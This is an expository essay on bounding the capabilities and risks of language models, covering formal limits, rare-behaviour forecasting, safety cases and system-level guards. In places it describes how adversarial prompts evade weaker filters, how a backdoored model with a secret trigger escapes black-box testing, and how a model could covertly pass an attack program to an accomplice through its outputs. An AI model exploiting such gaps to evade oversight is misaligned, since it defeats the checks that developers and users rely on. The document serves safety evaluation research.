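Rice's theorem is about checking arbitrary programs. Engineers can instead design a program so that a desired property is easy to prove. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with components that provably have the property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Engineers can build infinitely many different systems this way, all with the property.

A network that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat might output 1.7. If an engineer adds a line of code that changes any output above 1 to 1 and any output below 0 to 0, the result is always a valid probability. Proving this requires no knowledge of the network.

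Melo and colleagues extend the idea with a judge, J, a program that checks every output. The software releases the output if J accepts it and a harmless default otherwise. As long as the model and J both halt, the system never releases anything that J rejects, however capable or badly behaved the model is. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because nobody has determined anything about the model itself.

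Writing J is then the hard part, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Checking that a number lies between 0 and 1 is easy, but to recognise "a program that breaks into the payroll server", J has to predict what arbitrary code will do, which is the kind of question Rice's theorem covers. J can still be safe if it releases only code that it can show to be harmless, but it will then reject a lot of harmless code that is too complicated to check.

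The main disagreement is about how much usefulness people would have to give up to make formal verification possible. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that it works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which people would want for problems like epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what people will want from a superintelligence, and it doesn't apply to a shop's chatbot.

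### A filter weaker than the model

In practice, developers often use a smaller and cheaper model as the judge, and cryptographers have proved a limit on such filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, considered a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. Their main theorem is, informally:

For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful outputs. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

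The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The filter has much less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would itself need checking.
- The filter lets innocent prompts through with high probability. Otherwise it could simply block everything.
- The filter's designers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights when it is in use.
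- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but that nobody can solve without first doing a certain amount of computation. Cryptographers believe that they exist but have not proved it.

The words "there exist a language model" limit what the theorem proves. Ball and colleagues constructed a model for the proof, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem rules out a recipe for fast filters that would work for every model, but it leaves open whether some filter works for the model that a particular company sells. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) puts the conclusion more strongly, reporting that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

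Ball and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that their model is artificial, which is that attackers have exploited weaknesses that cryptographers considered contrived. In 2016, someone stole more than $60 million from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money) on the Ethereum network, using a flaw that experts had seen as a theoretical edge case. Such attacks are a good reason to distrust a filter, but they don't prove that any given filter will fail.

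Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. Again the proof uses a specially constructed model, and a specially chosen standard of harm that the filter cannot consult directly. They note that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. So their result doesn't affect a filter that lets through only a number from 1 to 5, but it is a problem for one that has to judge the consequences of a long business plan. In their example, such a plan might subtly recommend turning away certain kinds of client.

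### An argument from Gödel's theorem

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) claims a still more general result. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that, whatever policy an organisation sets for blocking prompts, some adversarial prompts will evade it. The proof adapts the incompleteness theorem of 1931, in which Gödel showed that a fixed set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

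Vassilev uses a version of the theorem that concerns the length of computer programs. Suppose a proof checker could verify, for some large n, a statement of the form "every program that prints the text x is longer than n bits". Someone could then write a short program that goes through all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of such a statement, and then prints x. This program needs only the checker, a few fixed instructions and the number n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits when n is a million. So for large n, the program is far shorter than n bits, yet it prints a text that supposedly no program that short can print. The checker therefore cannot verify any such statement once n is large enough, although infinitely many of them are true.

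This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion. In the proof, x is a prompt that the policy already blocks, and the true but unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to print x. The proof doesn't depend on whether the prompt is harmful or can get past the policy. A policy that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample to the conclusion, because the theorem holds for that policy and yet no prompt evades it.

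The version for models with finite context windows has another flaw. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about x is false. Vassilev counts it as satisfying the theorem because nobody can prove it, but the theorem is supposed to be about truths that nobody can prove.

NIST presents the proof as a reason for developers to keep monitoring and updating their guardrails rather than rely on a fixed set. This advice is sensible because of the long record of successful attacks, which Vassilev also cites, and it would be just as sensible without the proof.

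### What a transformer can compute in one pass

All of these results limit what people can establish about a model. Other theorems limit the model itself, so they do provide upper bounds.

The halting problem sets one limit on what language models can do. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that any language model that tries to answer every question of the form "does this program stop on this input?" will get infinitely many of them wrong. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could store the correct answers to those in a table, use the model for the rest, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The limit applies to all future models of any size. Rice's theorem implies that no model can correctly decide for every program whether it has a certain kind of security flaw. A model could still find one flaw in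 one program, which is all an attacker needs to break into a server.

A more specific limit comes from the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer prompt adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that stores numbers with restricted precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends this result to levels of precision far beyond what is practical. TC⁰ contains the functions that a circuit of fixed depth can compute if the number of its components grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each component can do a simple kind of counting, such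 as outputting 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1.

TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers. It probably doesn't include working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, where each gate may depend on the result of the one before. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The limit also concerns what happens as inputs get longer, and doesn't specify the length at which a given model will start to fail.

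The limit on what a model can compute in a single pass bounds its capability only if the model isn't allowed to reason in writing. When a model writes down its intermediate results, as current models routinely do, each new token requires another pass, which can use everything written so far. A model with 100 layers can take 100 steps in sequence in one pass, and a million steps if it writes 10,000 tokens. The result by Schuurmans and colleagues is the extreme case, in which unlimited output lets a model run any program.

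### How much a prompt can convey

A model also can't do what its user fails to communicate. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats the prompt as a channel that carries a limited amount of information. After processing the prompt, the model can hold only so much information about the task the user has in mind. If that limit is lower than the amount needed to pick out one task from the possible ones, the model can't distinguish some tasks from each other. It has to treat them in the same way, so it will make errors that more data or a larger network cannot remove.

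In their main example, a patient has a pain level θ somewhere between 0 and 1 but reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. Every level within an interval of width Δ = 0.1 leads to the same report. The model's best guess is the middle of the interval, and if all the levels in it are equally likely, the average squared error is Δ²/12. Mguni and colleagues measure loss as the squared error divided by 2σ², where σ² is the natural variation between patients. The average loss therefore cannot fall below

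Δ²/(24σ²) = 1/(2400σ²),

however good the model is.

The calculation is correct, but this floor comes from the ten-point scale, not from language in general. A patient who used a hundred-point scale would lower it by a factor of 100. Mguni and colleagues themselves suggest that images and other inputs can convey more. Even a text prompt of 100 tokens can carry about 1,660 bits, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length. The limit mostly affects users whose needs are hard to put into words, and a person who wants a program to break into a payroll server can ask for it in one sentence.

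Their other theorem is more useful for setting bounds. Suppose a safety rule prevents a medical system from ever giving a probability above 60% that a patient needs urgent care. If a patient's true probability is 90%, the system's answer must be wrong, and a better model would not help. Mguni and colleagues rightly present this as a drawback of safety rules, but the rule also sets an upper bound on the system's outputs that holds regardless of the model's ability.

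### Guessing a key

Cryptography provides a limit that anyone can calculate. A file encrypted with a key of 128 random bits has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need roughly 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Intelligence doesn't help, because the key is random. Without information about the key, a person, a simple script and a language model all have the same 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right with each guess.

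This bound applies only to trying keys one at a time. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no weakness that would allow a faster attack, and a cipher that seems secure can turn out to have one. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, ordinary computers would need trillions of years to break RSA, a widely used form of encryption, but in 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor discovered a method that would let a quantum computer do so relatively easily.

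The way people implement a secure cipher can also make it insecure. In *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*, on his website, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes researchers who found that an attacker can break standard ciphers in linear time if engineers build them as neural networks in the natural way. Linear time means that the effort grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The attacker feeds in numbers other than the 0s and 1s that the cipher expects.

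Most attackers would bypass the cipher, since they could steal the key, guess the owner's password, or persuade an employee to open the file. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) repeats his old warning that cryptography is poorly suited to the main problems of network security, including viruses, identity theft and break-ins. A language model that helped someone break into a payroll server would probably find a way around the encryption, so the 10¹³ years would be irrelevant.

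### Harms that fall below the ceilings

Generality doesn't remove any of these limits. A model that can discuss every subject still can't search 2¹²⁸ keys, correctly determine for every program whether it halts, reliably guess a random number it has no information about, or do more computation than its hardware allows. It is therefore false that no one can give any upper bound on what a general-purpose model can do.

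But these bounds rarely exclude the harms people fear. Most of them show only that a model cannot succeed in every case, or cannot succeed by one particular method, while someone who wants to do harm needs to succeed only once and can use any method that works.

No theorem about the limits of computation and information can show that a task is beyond every machine if a human expert has already done it, because the task must be possible within those limits. People have already broken into company servers, run convincing frauds and made nerve agents. To show that a particular model cannot help with a nerve agent, someone would need evidence about what that model has learned, and at present developers get most of that evidence by testing it.

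## The case that testing can support an upper estimate

Researchers who take an empirical view of language models claim that testing can show that a particular behavior happens less often than a stated rate, and that this is enough for many decisions. They accept that no test can show that a model will never behave that way. They want to treat models in much the same way as new aircraft and drugs. Regulators have no proof that an aircraft will never crash or that a drug will never harm anyone. Nobody can predict from first principles everything a molecule will do in a human body, so before approval a drug company gives its product to a few thousand people, counts the side effects, and works out how common an unseen side effect could still be.

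### The rule of three

The calculation that put the rate of X below about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean conversations works for any number of independent trials, n. If X has probability p on each trial, the chance of a clean run, in which X never occurs, is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester sets this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

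p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no instance of X in n trials can put the rate of X below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean trials, one in a million takes 3 million, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. Testers can still set a bound if X occurs a few times. One occurrence in n trials gives a bound of about 4.7/n, and two give about 6.3/n.

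The rule's main advantage is that the tester doesn't need to understand the network or list its capabilities. The same formula applies to a spam filter and to the most general model yet built.

Testing is limited by the number of trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, while test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, a billion queries would produce a million harmful answers.

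Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that nobody can establish by testing the failure rates required of programs like those that control aircraft, where the target may be 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a program meets that target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 34 years on 10,000 machines.

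Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar view using Bayes' theorem. If engineers begin by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and the program then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as knowledge of the design.

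Testing a language model is faster than testing an aircraft, because a prompt takes seconds and an hour of flight control takes an hour. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran more than 4 billion inputs through small models to get true rates for checking their estimates. At a tenth of a cent per trial, 3 billion trials of a commercial model would cost $3 million, plus the cost of grading the answers. A large developer could afford that, so the number of trials is not a decisive objection.

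### Tests that resemble real use

The key assumption is that the tester samples inputs so that they follow the pattern of inputs in real use. Reliability engineers call this pattern the operational profile. Hours of testing without a failure are evidence about a program's failure rate in service only if the test inputs follow that profile.

Testers can easily break this assumption by accident. Suppose 3,000 test prompts consist of 100 scenarios with 30 paraphrases each, and a model that fails one paraphrase of a scenario fails them all. The tester then has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%, not 0.1%. If the grader detects only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles. And if the developer retrains the model, the earlier trials tested a different model, so strictly the count starts again.

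The rule can tolerate some mismatch between testing and use. Suppose every kind of prompt is at most k times as common in real use as it was in the tests. The rate of X in use is then at most k times its rate in the tests, and the bound becomes

3k/n.

With 3,000 clean trials and k = 10, the bound weakens to one in a hundred. But an attacker can make k enormous by finding one prompt that works and sending it every time. If the tests would have drawn that prompt once in a billion trials, k is a billion and the formula gives no useful bound.

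When k or the number of users is large, testers can get more out of testing by either extracting more information from each trial or estimating probabilities much smaller than 1/n.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Testers learn little from recording only that a model refused, because the same prompt might produce a harmful answer one time in fifty or one time in a trillion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. They use these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set than the one they tested.

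They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

for some constants a and b. On a graph this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

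Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 prompts the worst one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst one in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about one in 60. A tester who took one answer per prompt would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong in the original 1,000, but the forecast is that a much larger group of users will come across a prompt that works fairly often.

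To check the method, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with a particular sentence of instructions. This is quick because one run of the network gives the probability of a fixed sentence, but it misses every other wording of the same instructions. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared them with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

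The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the forecasts outside that factor-of-ten range were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for anyone who wants an upper estimate.

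The method did better on some related questions. One is how often a prompt will exceed a given threshold, for example a 50% chance of producing a telltale keyword. The average error here was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of six or seven, while the simpler method was wrong by more than three orders. Another is the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment is harmful, which is

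1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The risk of at least one dangerous output across many attempts can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one, because small chances add up. Jones and colleagues forecast this risk from 1,000 prompts with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

They also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searching for keywords anywhere in the text. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another test, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions that put it in different jobs, to see whether any would lead it to choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

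These are good results for a method that relies on ten data points, but they don't establish a bound. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running that many queries. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source. Their imagined attackers, unlike real ones, don't adapt to what the model does. The method therefore accounts for scale but assumes k = 1.

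### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, propose a way to get a useful bound when k is large. A tester could draw inputs from a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything a user might send. Harmful inputs would then be extremely rare in the tests, but if the tester could show that their probability was small enough, multiplying it by k would still give a useful bound on their probability in use. If k is 10⁸, for example, a rate below 10⁻¹⁰ in the tests means a rate below 1% in use. This requires a way to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling to measure.

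They studied the problem in a very simple setting, using transformers with one, two or four layers and estimating the probability that a model's most likely next token was a chosen target. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They picked targets with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method roughly 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these targets even once.

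Importance sampling is a family of methods that search for inputs that produce the target, then correct for having searched. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and counts each success as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one real input in 100 million, and the altered distribution includes it half the time. Each success then counts as 2 × 10⁻⁸, and since half of the trials succeed, the average is 10⁻⁸, the correct probability. Wu and Hilton chose which inputs to favour using the network's gradients, which show how changing each token would affect the target's score.

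The other family makes an estimate without looking for a successful input. A transformer reduces the whole input to a list of numbers, called activations, just before it scores the possible next tokens. Wu and Hilton recorded these activations for a set of inputs and split each list into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

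The importance-sampling methods did best. On the four-layer model, the most accurate of them had a typical error of a factor of about five (the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale), compared with about nine for recombining activations and 14 for the best constant guess. All the methods would look less accurate in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using a formula fitted to targets with known probabilities, which nobody would have outside the experiment.

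Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models again without that adjustment. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no successful input and so gave an estimate of zero, the worst possible error for an upper estimate. Recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for these targets.

Their own method breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each round and takes nine rounds to reach the target, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, but more scattered from one target to the next.

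Which method is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the recombining method scored better than theirs because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might well prefer it for that reason. But a method that overestimates on tests with known answers may still underestimate on the next model, and Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds. Nobody has shown that either activation method works on a model of commercial size, on natural prompts, or on harms that take more than one token to produce.

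### An argument from inability

The methods so far estimate how often a model does something. Developers often want to claim instead that the model is incapable of giving serious help with some harm, even to a person who tries hard to get it. They support such claims with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case that relies on the model's lack of ability is called an inability argument.

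Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for one in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (2024), using cyberattacks as the example. A developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims. The developer identifies how the model could lead to harm, derives proxy tasks from this (tasks that stand in for the harm and are safe to test), decides how to run the tests, and connects the results back to the main claim. The argument also needs a margin in case the testers missed something. With invented numbers, the argument for the break-in at the payroll server might run as follows.

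| Step | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The main danger is that the model helps an unskilled criminal break into the server | Judged |
| Proxy task | A model that could give this help could also complete at least 20% of a set of easier practice break-ins | Judged |
| Elicitation | The testers' prompts, tools and repeated attempts drew out most of what the model can do | Partly measured, mostly judged |
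| Result | The model succeeded in none of 300 attempts | Measured |
| Margin | The gap between the result and 20% is wide enough to cover what the testers missed | Gap measured, adequacy judged |
| Conclusion | The model cannot give this help | Judged, from all of the above |

If the 300 attempts are independent, the rule of three puts the success rate below 1%. Better prompting would have to raise it twentyfold to reach the danger level. This is a serious argument, and it is specific enough for critics to challenge. For example, a hacker who knows a way into the server that uses none of the skills in the practice break-ins can dispute the second row.

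However, the 95% confidence applies only to the fourth row. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of each of the claims about the harm, the proxy and the elicitation, and these judgements are independent. The expert can then be only about 73% sure that all three are true. Running 30,000 attempts instead of 300 would tighten the measured figure a hundredfold but leave the 73% unchanged. Two of the claims also rest on disputed assumptions. The proxy claim assumes that a model which fails at easy tasks will fail at hard ones, and the elicitation claim assumes that the testers tried about as hard as an attacker would.

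Even the measured row can involve judgement if someone has to grade the answers. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological dangers, using another language model as the judge, and had three experts grade a sample of the same answers. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts. But on a 100-point scale, it scored the models about 24 points higher for resisting manipulation, which makes them look safer than the experts thought, and about 18 points higher for the harmfulness of their answers, which makes them look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. An inability argument depends on the absolute figure, because the margin is measured from a fixed level.

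They also found that hazardous knowledge rose within every model family over 41 months of releases. Developers can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability only while it fails the tests, so on this evidence they should expect the margin of failure to shrink with each new model.

### Triggers that tests rarely contain

The most direct challenge to all this is a preprint, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. It considers a tester who can see a model's outputs but not its insides, and a model with a hidden switch. On most inputs the model behaves exactly like a safe one. On inputs containing a trigger, it does something harmful. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and δ the share of real inputs that do. The chance that m independent tests all miss it is

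(1 − ε)ᵐ.

If a trigger appears in 0.1% of inputs, a test of 1,000 independently sampled inputs has a 37% chance of missing it. A tester needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

This is again the rule of three, applied in reverse. The preprint adds the distinction between ε and δ. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose makers rarely tested it in snow. For an owner in a snowy region, δ is close to 1 on winter trips, even if nobody intended to deceive.

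Srivastava proves that whatever method the tester uses to estimate the harm in real use, the expected error for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where L is the difference in harm between triggered and untriggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ and L both equal to 1, and the same 1,000 tests, the error is at least nine percentage points. With 10,000 tests the floor falls to about 0.001 of a percentage point. The theorem is therefore devastating when triggers are much rarer than 1/m in the tests, and almost irrelevant when they are more common.

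A second theorem covers testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. If a random mathematical function decides which inputs are triggers, no strategy has more than an mε chance of finding one. But in that construction, triggers are on average as rare in real use as in the tests, and the guaranteed error is at most ε/4, so the result matters mainly if someone finds out where the triggers are.

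A third theorem deals with that case. Srivastava describes a model built with a function that is easy to reverse only with a secret key. Someone who holds the key can trigger the model's unsafe behavior every time, while a tester without it has practically no chance of telling the model from a safe one. The proof depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and it requires someone to have built the trigger into the model. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems are about worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

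The two sides agree about the arithmetic. In the notation used earlier, k = δ/ε, so if δ = 1 and ε = 0.001, k is 1,000. Then 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 3k/n = 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The two sides disagree about how large k is for real models and real users. For shoppers asking about refunds, a developer can take test prompts from past conversations and keep k fairly close to 1. For a determined attacker, nobody has a good way to limit k by testing alone.

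### What inspection could add

Someone who can see inside a model might be able to estimate how likely an output is without finding an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code 256 bits long. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so a search would fail and the estimate would be zero. But someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and put the probability of that hash at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

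Srivastava proposes a probe, a small program that uses the model's activations to predict whether the hidden switch is on. If the probe's error rates are known, a tester can run it on real prompts, correct for its errors, and estimate how often the switch is on in use. For a probe that is right 90% of the time whether the switch is on or off, the preprint's formula requires about 62,000 samples to estimate the harm to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

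This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the tester has samples from real use, which the theorems about outside testers do not allow. An outside tester who had such samples and could grade the model's answers to them would need only about 740 samples for the same accuracy. The second is that somebody already knows how accurate the probe is. Measuring that accuracy requires examples of the model with the switch on, and the lack of such examples was the original problem.

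The proof also has a mistake. It estimates how harmful triggered inputs are from the test prompts that the probe flags, but when triggers are rare, nearly all of those flags are false alarms. Suppose one test prompt in a thousand contains a trigger, every triggered answer is harmful and no other answer is. Per thousand prompts, the 90% accurate probe will flag about one triggered prompt and 100 harmless ones. The preprint's correction then puts the harm for triggered inputs at about 0.01, when the true figure is 1. A better correction exists, but it needs enough triggered examples.

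The idea behind the probe is still reasonable, because a hidden switch has to correspond to something in the network, but finding it in a large model is an unsolved research problem. In the meantime, a developer who can't measure what happens on every prompt can make k smaller by controlling which prompts reach the model.

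## The case for restricting the task and the interface

A shop that uses a language model to answer questions about refunds controls the prompts, what the model can read, which tools the software connects to it, and what happens to each answer. Some researchers therefore try to bound what such a system can do, without trying to bound what the model could do elsewhere. The system has a known task, so engineers can assess it in the way that Khlaaf found impossible for general-purpose models.

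### Why the same text can be harmless or harmful

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this position in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their first example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure that a model never writes a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

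Narayanan and Kapoor think most misuse works this way. A terrorist trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask. Someone spreading disinformation could request an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that most defences should sit where attackers use the generated text, as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already do. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's whole history, which may include hundreds of requests and so reveals more than any single prompt.

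The phishing example is convincing because the harmful email and the harmless one can be identical. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text, which are a problem whatever the user does with them. A program that breaks into a payroll server falls somewhere in between. A security tester might have a good reason to want one, but a developer can refuse to supply it and still let the model write emails. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

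The biology example is less convincing now. The essay argues that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. But a model that could coach a novice through the laboratory work would make that easier too, and by 2025 several developers could not rule out that their own models could do this.

### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, reach a similar view from the practice of building critical machines. They distinguish "safe AI", where the model itself is trustworthy, from the "safe use of AI", where the system stays safe even when the model is wrong. They consider safe AI an intractable goal for opaque models. For safe use, engineers treat the model as an untrusted black box and put independent checks around it.

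Their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), explains the reasoning. Engineers can try to avoid faults, but this requires a near-complete understanding of how each critical component works, which nobody has for a large neural network. They can also accept that faults will happen and stop them from causing harm, which requires a clear statement of what must not happen and a guard, a separate component that checks outputs as Melo and colleagues' judge does.

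Suppose a model plans the routes for a delivery company. Ordinary software can check that every parcel is on exactly one van, that no van is overloaded and that no driver works more than nine hours. These checks work regardless of how the model made the plan.

Guards are less reliable when they need to perceive the world. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which is difficult without AI. Suppose the main network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 decisions, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes. Together they fail about once in a million decisions. But if both networks learned from the same photographs and the guard misses half of the mistakes, they fail once in 2,000 decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend several layers of guards that differ from the system they check. They also propose "micro-ODDs", very small operational design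 domains, to reduce how much anyone has to trust a guard's perception.

The approach gets weaker as the model does more of the work. Bloomfield and Rushby's scale runs from the self-driving car, which has plenty of conventional engineering around the AI, to a general assistant that can do almost any task a person does at a computer. They concede that it is hard to specify a correct result for such an assistant, or to check for one. They also point out that the assistant may cause harm by working well, for example when it helps a criminal search for software vulnerabilities. Their method is therefore much more promising for the delivery company than for ChatGPT.

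### Who knows the context

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli distinguish "upstream" safety work on the model itself from "downstream" safety work on a particular application. They argue that downstream work is essential for understanding what harm a general-purpose model's failures could do. One application already in use, mentioned by Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *What's Your Context* (2025), explains a self-driving car's decisions as it makes them. If the system wrongly reports that the car braked for a cyclist, the mistake hardly matters to an owner who reads the report the next day, but it could be dangerous to a driver who is using it to decide whether to take the wheel. An upstream test could measure how often the explanations are wrong, but judging the harm requires knowing how they are used.

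*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties every safety case to a given context. Engineers have used safety cases for six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and car industries, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). An inability argument about a model is more ambitious because it is supposed to hold in every context where people might use the model.

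The company that knows the context in which a model will be used usually knows little about the model. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars, notes that such companies have no control over the model's training and very little over its architecture. McDermid and colleagues suggest giving these companies guidance on how a general-purpose model can deviate from what people intended, to include in their own analysis. That would help, but the guidance would probably be incomplete, for the same reason that nobody has a complete list of a model's capabilities. The companies would need it less if they could set limits on the system that hold no matter what the model outputs.

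### Choosing from a fixed list

The strictest way to restrict a model's output is to let it choose only from answers that people have written in advance. Software can set the scores of unwanted tokens to minus infinity before the softmax step. Since exp(−∞) = 0, those tokens can never appear, whatever the prompt. A model that sorts customers' messages into five departments can then output only a digit from 1 to 5.

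An answer from a list of m options conveys at most

log₂ m

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Five options give about 2.3 bits, and n calls give at most n log₂ m. Suppose the model were somehow trying to pass a compressed attack program of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, to an accomplice who could read the digits. It would need about 3,450 calls. With free text it would need only five answers of 100 tokens, since each can carry about 1,660 bits.

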